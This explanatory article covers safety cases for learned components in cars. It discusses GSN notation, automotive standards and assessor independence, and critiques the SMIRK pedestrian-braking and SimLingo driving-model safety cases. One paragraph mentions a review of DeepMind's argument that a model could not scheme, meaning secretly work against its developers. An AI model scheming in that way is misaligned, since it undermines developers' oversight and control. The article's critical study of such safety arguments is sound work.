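# Safety evidence for machine-learning components in vehicles and other safety-critical products

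## Safety cases, learned components and who checks them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, air-traffic control, military aircraft and some medical devices, and in several of these industries regulators require one before the system can run. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical systems now also use learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Examples include a camera system that detects pedestrians and a hospital program that predicts which patients will fall seriously ill. These components are hard to cover in a safety case because much of the usual evidence for software does not exist for them. The company that writes the safety case also sells the product, so it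 matters who else reads the case and how much they see.

### A safety case in miniature

Take a car with a camera that reads road signs, the example that Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use throughout. Such a sign reader can miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed. It can confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. It can also read a sign correctly and put it in the wrong place, so that the car brakes on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit. A very small safety case for the missed stop sign might look like this, with invented numbers:

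- Claim: the sign reader is acceptably safe at stop signs, in daylight, on town roads with a 30 mph limit.
- Sub-claim: it misses fewer than one stop sign in 1,000.
- Evidence: a test on 3,000 recorded approaches to stop signs, none of them used in training, with no misses.
- Assumption: the 3,000 approaches are a fair sample of those the car will meet.

The step from the evidence to the sub-claim is arithmetic. If the true miss rate were one in 1,000, the chance of no misses in 3,000 independent approaches would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or just under 5%. A test with no misses therefore gives about 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. That conclusion is worth much less if the engineers recorded every approach in one city during one dry summer, even though the calculation is the same.

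The step from the sub-claim to the claim is weaker. A car that passes ten stop signs a day and misses one in 1,000 will miss one roughly every hundred days. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else would stop the car, such as a map that marks the junction. The miniature case contains nothing about such safeguards. A careful reviewer would record this objection. Engineers call a recorded doubt like this a defeater.

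The usual way to draw such an argument is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from SCSC, a British club of safety engineers. Each claim, or "goal", goes in a rectangle. A reference to a piece of evidence, or "solution", goes in a circle, and an assumption goes in an oval marked with the letter A. In the example, an arrow with a solid head runs from the top rectangle down to the sub-claim, and a second one runs from the sub-claim to a circle for the test report. An arrow with a hollow head runs sideways from the sub-claim to the oval. The limits to daylight and town roads go in a context box beside the top claim. An author can add a parallelogram to explain why the sub-claims are enough, and a hollow diamond to mark a branch that still needs work. Loops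 are not allowed, because no goal may support itself, even indirectly.

An assumption in GSN is by definition a statement that the author has chosen not to substantiate, and it applies to everything beneath the box it is attached to. The argument in a tidy diagram can therefore depend on a single assumption that nobody tested. SCSC warns that using the notation to present an argument "does not establish the truth of that argument", and recommends that reviewers argue against it.

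### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

With ordinary software, an engineer writes a requirement, for instance that cruise control must switch off within a tenth of a second when the driver touches the brake. A programmer writes code to meet it, a second programmer reads the code, and a tester runs a test and records which requirement it checks. An assessor can then trace each requirement to its test and each line of code to the reason for it.

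Nobody can write the equivalent requirement for recognising a stop sign. One frame of high-definition video contains more than six million numbers, and no engineer can list every combination that shows a stop sign half hidden by a branch. Engineers collect images and give each one its correct label. They assume that some unknown function f gives the right label for every possible image. They adjust a model h until its outputs closely match the labels on the collected images, and hope that h also approximates f on new images. As Paterson and colleagues put it, representative data sets take the place of a detailed software specification.

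The old methods are less effective at every stage. If the training images include no snow-covered stop signs, the gap violates no written requirement, but a snow-covered sign becomes an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in training. Code review helps little because the model's behaviour depends on a great many learned numbers that mean little to a human reader, even though the program that runs the model may be short and flawless. Testing still works, but a pass on one image does not guarantee a pass on a slightly different one, so the evidence is statistical. Its value depends on the verification data, the images that engineers keep out of training and use to check the finished model.

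This means relying heavily on testing, as Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues at the consultancy Critical Systems Labs point out in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (2025). They also expect the time between software updates to shrink from years to months or even weeks. A retrained model is in effect a new component, so a test report on the old one does not automatically cover it. Paterson and colleagues' remedy is AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the safety argument alongside the model.

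### The four standards

Four documents written by industry committees recur in safety cases for cars. They bind a manufacturer mainly when a contract or law refers to them.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, known to engineers as ISO 26262, dates from 2011, and part of its next edition was out in draft in October 2026. It deals with faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. BSI, the British standards body, says in its summary of the first edition that the standard does not cover performance without a fault. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. These ratings give a level from A (lowest) to D. The maker must produce a safety case and, at the higher levels, obtain an assessment. The higher the level, the more independent the assessor must be. At level D the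 assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over release, but can work elsewhere in the same company.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no component has malfunctioned. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) traces such risks to limits in perception, decision-making or specification. Engineers who follow the standard look for the conditions that trigger these failures and sort driving scenarios into known and unknown ones. The unknown scenarios are difficult to address because no test plan can list them.

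*Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2023), published by Underwriters Laboratories, is a standard for safety cases. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions without human supervision, but not driver assistance, where the system steers and brakes while a person must watch the road and remain responsible. The publisher states that the standard sets no pass mark for performance and no acceptable level of risk. The assessment concentrates on whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed.

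UL 4600 requires an independent assessor. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to its text, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor can come from inside the company and mainly audits completeness and traceability. The substantive technical assessment is a self-assessment that draws on expertise within the development team.

The two standards can also lead engineers to write the safety argument at different stages. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) find that the car industry commonly writes it last, after the test results are in. They cite earlier work by Hobbs and colleagues, who thought ISO 26262 could be read as supporting that order and UL 4600 as supporting the reverse, with development based on the safety case. Engineers who write the argument last tend to fit it to whatever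 evidence they already have. Loba and colleagues acknowledge that ISO 26262 allows engineers to revise earlier work.

The newest of the four is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover their shortcomings, with clauses on data sets, testing, monitoring on the road and retraining. Its drafters concede that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee a low enough risk, given how varied AI systems are and how fast they change, and they require the maker to construct a safety argument specific to the project. Which documents apply depends on the function. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a car battery's remaining charge, because no complex sensors are involved.

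*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sketches a safety argument for a vehicle that contains a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with delayed steering as the hazard. It concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for that purpose.

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a different problem, with tools that explain a model's behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis that follows a chain from a triggering condition, through an error in the AI system, to dangerous behaviour. SHAP, the most common explanation tool in a survey of 84 papers on automated driving, ranks the inputs that mattered most. The researchers derived 19 criteria from the standards and AMLAS, and SHAP's type of output met four, partly met six and failed nine. In one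 failure, the real cause, a change in brightness, ranked eighth. The researchers chose a demanding reading of "cause" and acknowledge that such tools would do better under a looser one. They prefer a causal graph, but the one they fitted to 1,996 driving clips connected only three of seven kinds of image disturbance to a change in the car's path.

ISO 26262 (at its higher levels) and UL 4600 both require an independent assessor, but both allow that assessor to be an employee of the manufacturer. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 mostly add to what there is to assess.

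### Degrees of independence

Strictly defined, independent assessment is a check by people who neither built the product nor gain from its release. Few checkers fully meet both conditions, and those who do often have the least access to information about the product.

| Checker | Who pays | What the checker may see |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague on the project | The maker, through a salary | Nearly everything, including doubts nobody wrote down |
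| Another department | The maker, through a salary | Whatever it requests, if managers cooperate |
| A paid outside firm | The maker, through a fee | What the contract opens up, usually in confidence |
| A public authority | Taxpayers, sometimes with fees from the maker | What the law entitles it to demand, plus what the maker volunteers |
| An unpaid researcher with the data | A university, a hospital or a grant | Published figures, public records or the researcher's own data; rarely the design |

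A colleague checking the team's work would know that all 3,000 stop-sign recordings came from one dry summer, perhaps from having helped to make them. But that colleague has the same deadline as the team and probably also believes that the summer was typical. A checker from another department would have a different manager but still work for the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside checks on leading AI companies, rejects internal audit alone as too weak to give credible assurance.

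An outside firm wants to protect its reputation but also to keep its client. DNV's *Automotive functional safety assessment (ISO 26262)*, a sales page from a large assessment company, offers to find the gaps in a maker's compliance and to provide independent confirmation within one service. It also promotes compliance as a "key differentiator" for car makers and suppliers. This is not improper, and such a firm may well catch errors that the maker's staff missed, but both parties would prefer a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safeguards against such conflicts of interest and treats a client's fees as a problem once they could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence.

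One way to limit the damage is to take the decision away from the assessor. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) makes the applicant responsible for supplying a safe vehicle, the assessor for testing it and the authority for deciding. The assessor is independent of the other two. The authority's decision still depends on what the tests covered.

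*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings", which they attributed more to the state of the field than to the company. They also worried that published criticism would discourage developers from sharing safety cases. Car makers can also choose whether to share theirs, since UL 4600 does not require them to make a safety case public.

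### Claims to assessors, claims to buyers and the law

The maker of the sign reader would tell an assessor that it misses fewer than one stop sign in 1,000 in daylight on 30 mph roads, assuming the test sample is fair. The assessor could ask for the recordings and dispute the sample. A buyer would more likely hear that the car reads road signs. That may also be true, but it leaves out the error rate, the assumption and the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and places the maker designed the system for.

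When makers do give the public a number, it often compares their vehicles with human drivers. The result depends on the baseline, which is the human crash rate used for comparison, and on the exposure, which is the amount of driving over which the maker counts its own crashes. A maker that chooses both has a lot of room to produce a flattering result. A statement that a product conforms to UL 4600 can mislead less obviously, because people may think it means the car has been judged safe, when it mainly means that the safety case meets the standard.

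The law determines whether anyone outside the company must approve a car before it goes on sale. Under the American system of self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. Those standards include tests of equipment such as brakes and electronic stability control, but passing them does not show that a car can drive well in traffic.

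Europe uses type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker may sell it. Loba and colleagues note that international regulation requires a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles.

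## SMIRK: a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. A Swedish consortium of companies and researchers built it to write and publish a full safety case for its learned component, a pedestrian detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson, Socha and colleagues, 2022) sets out the argument, and the consortium released the code, the test reports and 185 gigabytes of images with it. The consortium believes nobody had done this before for driver assistance. Car makers seldom let outsiders see a safety case, but with SMIRK, readers can follow one hazard from the first requirement to the last test and check the arithmetic.

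### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK's only function is to brake for pedestrians while a person drives the car. Its operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers a single-lane country road through open fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

The decision takes five steps:

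1. A radar picks up an object ahead. Ordinary code works out the time to a collision if neither the car nor the object changes course or speed. SMIRK goes on to the next step only when that time is under four seconds.
2. The pedestrian detector searches the latest camera image for a person and draws a box around any that it finds. It is a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used open-source image-recognition model, which the team trained from scratch on simulated images.
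3. An anomaly detector checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. If they do not, SMIRK ignores the object.
4. A few hand-written rules weed out absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the detection survives and the confidence is high enough, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The anomaly detector is meant to catch out-of-distribution inputs. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to about 3% of its original size and then rebuilds it. The team trained it only on the training images, so it rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK measures the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures as a mean squared error, (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where xᵢ is an original pixel value, x′ᵢ is the rebuilt one and n is the number of values. If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object for the rest of the encounter.

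The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a single odd object made too little difference in an image that was mostly road and sky. They now cut out the area around the bounding box and stretch it to a fixed shape.

### Six stages and 34 artefacts

The safety case follows AMLAS, the six-stage method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls for 34 "artefacts", which are documents, data sets and results, and gives each a letter code from A to HH. Twelve make up the argument itself, with a GSN template and a completed version for each stage. The other 22 are the descriptions, data and results that the argument refers to.

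| Stage | What the developer must establish | Main evidence for SMIRK | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What the component must do for the vehicle to be safe | System description, operational design domain, two hazards | 7 |
| 2. Requirements | What that means in measurable terms | Numerical limits on errors, records of a formal inspection | 4 |
| 3. Data | That the data are good enough for training and testing | Data requirements, three separate sets of images, a log of how the team made them | 9 |
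| 4. Learning | That the developers built the model sensibly and it passes their own tests | The trained model, a log of design decisions, internal test results | 5 |
| 5. Verification | That the model passes on data with no part in its development | Results on the verification data | 4 |
| 6. Deployment | That the component still works inside the whole system | Simulated driving scenarios, their results, a log of known errors | 5 |

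A failure in one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For example, after a poor verification result, the team might add training images or a requirement it had overlooked.

Stage 3 of AMLAS requires data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In SMIRK, relevance meant images of the right sort of road, taken from the height of a car's camera. Completeness meant, among other things, including pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. For balance, the team started from Swedish accident statistics. Adult men make up 57% of pedestrians killed and 50% of the data set. Women make up 31% of deaths, but the team raised their share of the data set to 37.5% to reduce possible bias. Accuracy took almost no extra work, because the simulator can label the pedestrian's pixels automatically.

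The whole argument depends on a top-level assumption that the safety requirements given to the learned component were the right ones. AMLAS leaves this to the wider safety process. Hawkins and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as an input to the method, so a team can complete all 34 artefacts without working out how many missed pedestrians would be too many.

### Braking for no reason, from hazard to test result

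SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a hazard workshop, the consortium considered the two ways SMIRK could violate this requirement. If it misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian could easily die, but the driver can still brake. Full braking for no reason, which the team calls "ghost braking", can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

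In stage 2, the team turned the second hazard into a requirement that the component reject objects unlike its training data. They then set a numerical limit, under which false detections within 80 metres must not exceed 0.1% of images. They counted per image because the more familiar false-positive rate requires a count of correct rejections. No such count exists, since an image contains countless patches of grass and sky where the detector rightly finds nobody.

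The detector also needed something to be wrong about. The simulator's catalogue offered plain geometric shapes, and these stand in for everything on a road that is not a person. The team divided the figures and shapes so that none appeared in more than one data set:

| Data set | Use | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
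| Internal test | The developers' own check | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | The final check, by other engineers | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

During stage 4 the developers set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave false detections in 0.1% of images on part of the development data. The internal test then produced 444 false detections in 105,588 images within 80 metres, or 0.42%, about four times the 0.1% limit. The developers had tuned the threshold on images whose only odd object was a cylinder, and it did not work as well on cones and spheres. With the anomaly detector switched on, false detections fell to 13.

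The verification data contain 208,884 images, of which 158,066 fall within the 80 metres that the limit covers. On these, the pedestrian detector alone made 330 false detections, or 0.21%, again above the limit. The anomaly detector cut this to 23, or 0.015%, and rejected every cube and pyramid. In stage 6 the team ran 13 scenarios with shapes on a collision course with the moving car, then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the settings. SMIRK did not brake for a shape in any run.

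On paper, then, the chain from hazard to result is complete. The pedestrian detector fails its own limit, and the system passes only because of the anomaly detector. Borg and colleagues state this openly and use it to argue for including an anomaly detector.

### What 0.015% per image means

At ten images a second, an error in 0.015% of images would occur about once every 11 minutes, and the 0.1% limit would allow one every 100 seconds. These are rates of errors in single images, not of ghost braking, and still less of accidents. Drivers would not tolerate a car that braked hard that often.

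SMIRK looks for a pedestrian only when the radar reports an object less than four seconds away, so it does not examine ten images in every second of driving. Successive images are nearly the same, so errors tend to come in runs, and several false detections in a row could cause a single braking event. For that braking to cause an accident, there usually has to be another vehicle close behind, and SMIRK's operational design domain has no other vehicles. An accident rate has to come from counting crashes over distance driven, which is the kind of evidence Waymo publishes.

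The definition of a false detection matters even more. The team counted a detection as false if the area shared by the detector's box and the true outline box was less than half the total area the two covered. A box around only the top half of a child can therefore count as false even though the car should brake. All 23 remaining errors were of this sort, since the anomaly detector had removed every shape. The 0.015% figure therefore overstates the risk of ghost braking.

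The 0.21% for the detector alone is misleading in the other direction, because about 97% of the verification images contain a pedestrian and so leave little opportunity for a false detection. Real country roads are mostly empty of people. The published tables imply that only about 5,900 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres show no pedestrian, and that about 300 of the 330 false detections occurred on those images. The detector was therefore wrong on about 5% of the images without a pedestrian, some 25 times the headline rate. The paper's text attributes the 330 errors about equally to pyramids and children, but the tables match that description only for the 990 errors at all distances. Within 80 metres, children account for about five of the 330.

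So the defence against ghost braking depends almost entirely on the anomaly detector, and the evidence verifying that detector is weaker than it looks from the number of images. The cubes and pyramids come from 40 simulated crossings (two shapes from two sides at ten distances), and the images within each crossing look much alike. Even if the crossings were independent trials, no failures in 40 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, by the same calculation as for the stop signs in the previous section.

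The anomaly detector is also switched off below 10 metres, because at close range it could not reliably tell cylinders from people. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. An object that SMIRK has rejected farther away stays rejected, which reduces the risk, but if something first appears at close range, the system would depend on the pedestrian detector alone.

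### The price in missed pedestrians

An autoencoder trained on three well-dressed adults can classify a person as an anomaly, as it would a pyramid. With the anomaly detector on, missed pedestrians within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. All the extra misses were within 50 metres.

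The overall miss rate within 50 metres was still only 3.2%, which met the required limit of 7%. But a rejection is permanent, so one bad image can make SMIRK ignore a worker for the whole encounter, and the results are counted per image, not per encounter. It is somewhat reassuring that all four system-test scenarios with a construction worker ended in braking and no collision.

Another requirement looks worse. As worded, it requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. That allows failures in 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The detector alone failed in 0.13% of sequences, which is within both limits. With the anomaly detector on, it failed in 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but not the requirement's. A reviewer should record this as a defeater, because the anomaly detector brought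 false detections under their limit but raised the share of failed sequences above 1%.

The trade may be acceptable because, when SMIRK wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the car carries on as if it had no such system, and the driver can still brake. Borg and colleagues rely on this argument, describing it as acceptable to leave the driver in control after an anomaly. The argument is reasonable for driver assistance, but it assumes an attentive driver and would not hold in a car without one.

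SMIRK recognised children well, even though its training images contain none. With the anomaly detector on, it recognised the child in 50,402 of 50,696 images within 80 metres, or 99.4%. Beyond 80 metres, where the requirements no longer apply, it recognised 76%, which the team attributes to how few pixels a distant child occupies. These results come from one simulated child, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, because the simulator had no other.

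The pedestrian detector performed worst on people at the edge of the image who were partly out of view. It recognised 84% of them on its own and 78% with the anomaly detector on. The 93% target applies to all pedestrians together, and this group accounts for only 1,031 images, so it has little effect on the average. Some of these people are just coming into view from the roadside, and detecting them matters most for emergency braking.

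The 93% target has a weak basis too. Hawkins and colleagues use an accuracy of 0.93 to illustrate how to word a requirement. The SMIRK team reused the number and then checked, in a feasibility study and later in system tests, that it worked for their system. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of injuries. The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues also says that safety requirements should include criteria for acceptable risk, such as a comparison with an existing system.

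### Twenty-five scenarios out of 2,430

Stage 6 tests the detector in a simulated moving car, because tests on single images cannot show whether the car stops in time. The team varied six things: the pedestrian's starting position, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. With three to six options for each, there are 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations. The team reduced these to 25 by pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of options at least once, on the theory that most failures depend on only one or two conditions.

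SMIRK started to brake in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second (40 to 11 km/h) before impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran straight at the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit them.

The team counted both as passes, because the test required SMIRK to start braking, not to prevent the collision. That is partly fair, since braking can't prevent every collision, but the second case still needs explaining. The car and the pedestrian were about a second apart at the start, and a car that brakes at full power for most of a second slows by far more than 0.01 metres per second. The published results show no delay between the radar's alarm and the command to brake. Perhaps the alarm came late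 or the simulated brakes were slow to act, and a hostile reviewer would ask for the full recording to check.

The reduction to 25 scenarios is also open to challenge. Borg and colleagues describe the set as covering every pair of options, but 25 scenarios are too few for that, because six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs and each scenario can cover only one of them. In the published list, just one pedestrian heads directly towards the car, and the car hit that pedestrian at almost full speed. One such scenario is not enough to tell whether the result was a fluke. In four other scenarios the pedestrian was the man in business clothes, a figure from the training data.

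### Separate engineers, shared simulator

AMLAS requires a team to keep verification independent of development. For SMIRK, the engineering firm Semcon led model development with support from RISE, a Swedish research institute. Engineers from another firm, Infotiv, led the verification and took no part in development. This separation guards against developers looking at the final test images and adjusting the model until it passes.

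The separation did not extend to the system tests. The paper's first three authors met online and concluded that SMIRK had met its two main requirements, one for pedestrians and one for shapes. They came from RISE and Semcon, which had built the model. People from the consortium's organisations also attended the hazard workshop and inspected the requirements, and Infotiv belonged to the consortium too. The main outside check on the safety case was the journal's peer review.

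The larger weakness is in the data, and more independent people would not have fixed it. The same simulator produced the training and the verification images. Every pedestrian figure walks the same 616 routes past a parked car, in the same landscape, and little else changes except the clouds. The verification images therefore test only whether the detector copes with a new figure in a familiar scene. If the simulator draws shadows or moving legs unrealistically, it does so in both sets, and even an impartial engineer would see a good result. Testing the detector on an hour of film from a real road could have revealed more, even if a member of the development team had done it.

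The safety case includes a claim that the test platform is representative of the platform on which SMIRK will operate. This is true because SMIRK will operate only in the simulator used for testing. For a real car, the same claim would be the hardest in the argument to support. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a simulator used to produce data may need separate assurance. In earlier work, the SMIRK team found that nearly identical scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators.

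### The limits that the team acknowledges

Borg and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that using a simulator especially weakens the examples of things that are not pedestrians, because a scene contains only what someone has scripted. They consider it an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. They also do not know how the safety case would change if SMIRK shared a car with other assistance systems, as it would in practice.

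They are also unsure whether more realistic radar signatures would have changed the results of the system tests. All the pedestrians have the same simulated signature, and all the shapes share a different, simpler one.

SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and the project could continue only after the team had largely removed the record of which partner contributed what. The team accepts that this weakens the work. It also makes the contributors' independence harder to confirm, even though the safety case's main appeal is its openness. The team says that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

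### What came after

The error rates come from a small 2022 model and don't show what current detectors can do, but the safety case is still useful as a worked example of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues, who include AMLAS's inventors, welcome it as impartial evidence of the method's benefits and limitations. Their 2025 version of AMLAS has 36 artefacts and is stricter in two places where SMIRK was weak.

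One is verification data. The 2025 version calls for realistic but difficult cases, gathered with an "adversarial mindset", even if that leaves the set unbalanced. For their stop-sign detector, the researchers would add combinations of conditions that human drivers or earlier automated systems found hard, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. SMIRK's verification images, which follow the same grid of routes as the training images, would not meet that requirement.

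The other is deployment, where the new version replaces SMIRK's log of known errors with a log of assumptions about the hardware, the software and the surroundings. The developer must check these assumptions before release and monitor them afterwards. Monitoring can reveal hazards nobody listed at the start. For example, clinical use of one hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed cases in which the software correctly found cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. Paterson and colleagues still see setting precise safety metrics for a learned component as an open question, so the next team may have no better source for a number like 93% than SMIRK's.

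SMIRK's anomaly detector checks only whether the object in the box resembles its training data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) take monitoring further in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They argue that a fixed safety argument can quickly go out of date as conditions change. For a car that parks itself, they feed measurements such as rain, fog, light and speed into a probability model, which recalculates during the drive how far to trust the object detector.

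*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the six stages to models that learn by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Simulated braking also remains a popular test bed. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) tries out a method for writing requirements, using a system much like SMIRK, with a learned pedestrian detector and conventional braking code. In both systems, the learned part only recognises people, and ordinary code controls how the car responds. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which cites SMIRK, examines SimLingo, a single model that does all the driving.

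## SimLingo: arguing safety when one model does all the driving

SMIRK's safety case could set a limit on missed pedestrians because one part of SMIRK only detects pedestrians, but SimLingo has no such part. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and outputs both text and a path for the car to follow. Renz, Chen and colleagues built it at the British self-driving company Wayve and the University of Tübingen (*SimLingo*, 2025). It drives only in the CARLA simulator.

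### From camera image to steering

Each driving decision takes five steps:

1. The software cuts the front camera's image into two tiles and converts them into 512 lists of numbers, which a language model can process alongside words.
2. It adds the car's speed, directions (the next two GPS points on the route or a command such as "turn left") and a prompt asking what the car should do next.
3. The model writes a short commentary, for instance that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing.
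4. With the commentary added to its input, the model puts out two sets of points. One gives the car's intended position every quarter of a second, and the other traces its path metre by metre.
5. Two conventional controllers work out the speed from the timed points and the steering from the path.

A single network of about a billion learned numbers turns the image into the points. It may well represent a pedestrian internally, but no engineer decided where or in what form.

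SimLingo learned to drive by imitating a rule-based program in the CARLA simulator. That program can read the simulator's internal state, so it knows where every pedestrian is. On a benchmark of 220 simulated routes, each about 150 metres long, SimLingo completed 67% without an infraction such as a collision or running a red light. This is about twice the rate of the best earlier model in the comparison, but still far too low for a real car.

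### The safety case and its missing evidence

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (March 2026) starts from a hazard that SMIRK did not have. A passenger can give SimLingo instructions, and might tell it to reverse while someone is standing behind the car. The researchers list five functions, including processing camera information properly and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as overtaking, stopping and making a U-turn. They ask what would happen if each function failed in each situation, and rate the danger using the car industry's usual method. They add "safe events", which ordinary hazard analysis leaves out, to describe what should happen when an instruction is harmless.

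The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The context boxes limit this claim to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Two of the sub-claims are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. For each, the researchers provide a pattern (a reusable GSN template with blanks to fill in) that divides the claim by driving situation. Under their method, the engineer then searches the system's documentation for suitable evidence to put at the bottom of each branch.

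Dividing the argument by situation is a sensible response to having no components to divide it by. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* tries another division for end-to-end systems, using a checklist from manufacturing quality control. But SimLingo's documentation contains little of the evidence that the argument needs:

| Claim | What SimLingo's developers measured | What is missing |
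|---|---|---|
| It processes camera information properly | Its answers to questions about the scene, which scored 58 out of 100 | Proof that its path depends on what it sees |
| It rejects dangerous instructions | No refusal rate | A refusal rate for each situation |
| It accepts safe instructions | 66% of routes without an infraction when it followed commands instead of GPS points | Results for a passenger's free-form requests |
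| It is sufficiently safe | 67% of routes without an infraction | A definition of "sufficiently" |

Most importantly, Renz and colleagues don't report how often SimLingo refuses unsafe instructions, though they trained it to do so. They also gave it a "dreaming" mode to check whether instructions affect its planned path at all. In this mode, SimLingo should plan a path for any instruction, including one to hit an object, but the car never drives that path. The published success rate of about 73% comes from this mode, so it partly measures how reliably SimLingo plans to do something dangerous when told to. An engineer could easily mistake it for evidence that SimLingo handles instructions safely.

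There are smaller gaps as well. U-turns are among the nine situations, but Renz and colleagues found that SimLingo could not follow an instruction to make one. They say it should accept safe instructions partly to avoid penalty points in the simulator, which concerns benchmark performance and has little to do with safety. They leave ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicts between what the model sees and what it reads, and the handling of uncertainty to future work. Their paper is best read as an outline of an argument about instructions. They have mostly yet to argue that SimLingo can drive safely when nobody gives it a bad instruction.

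### One missed child

If a child runs out from behind a parked van and a car using SMIRK does not brake, an engineer can check whether the radar triggered an alert, whether the detector drew a box around the child, and whether the anomaly detector rejected that box. Each fault has its own remedy. With SimLingo, the engineer has a path that goes through the child and perhaps a sentence of commentary. The model may have failed to detect the child, predicted that the child would stop, or got both right and still output the wrong points for the path. The engineer can add more examples of children to the training data but cannot be sure that this addresses the cause.

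The safety case also loses a large amount of evidence that is easy to collect. The SMIRK team could test the detector on more than 150,000 separate images, whereas a test of a whole drive gives one result per run. By the same arithmetic as in the stop-sign example, it would take about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show that SimLingo fails to brake for the child less than once in 1,000 times. SimLingo succeeds on 88% of its runs on the benchmark's emergency-braking routes. Some of the failures may be infractions other than failing to brake, but 88% is far below the 99.9% that this target requires.

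Scenario tests are still the most direct replacement, because they check what the car does. Engineers can get more from each recording by altering it. *Lost in Fog* (2026) takes 1,996 real driving sequences, adds camera noise, fog and other disturbances, and measures how far an NVIDIA model's planned path shifts. This can reveal weaknesses that ordinary test drives would rarely expose, although a recorded scene cannot react to the car.

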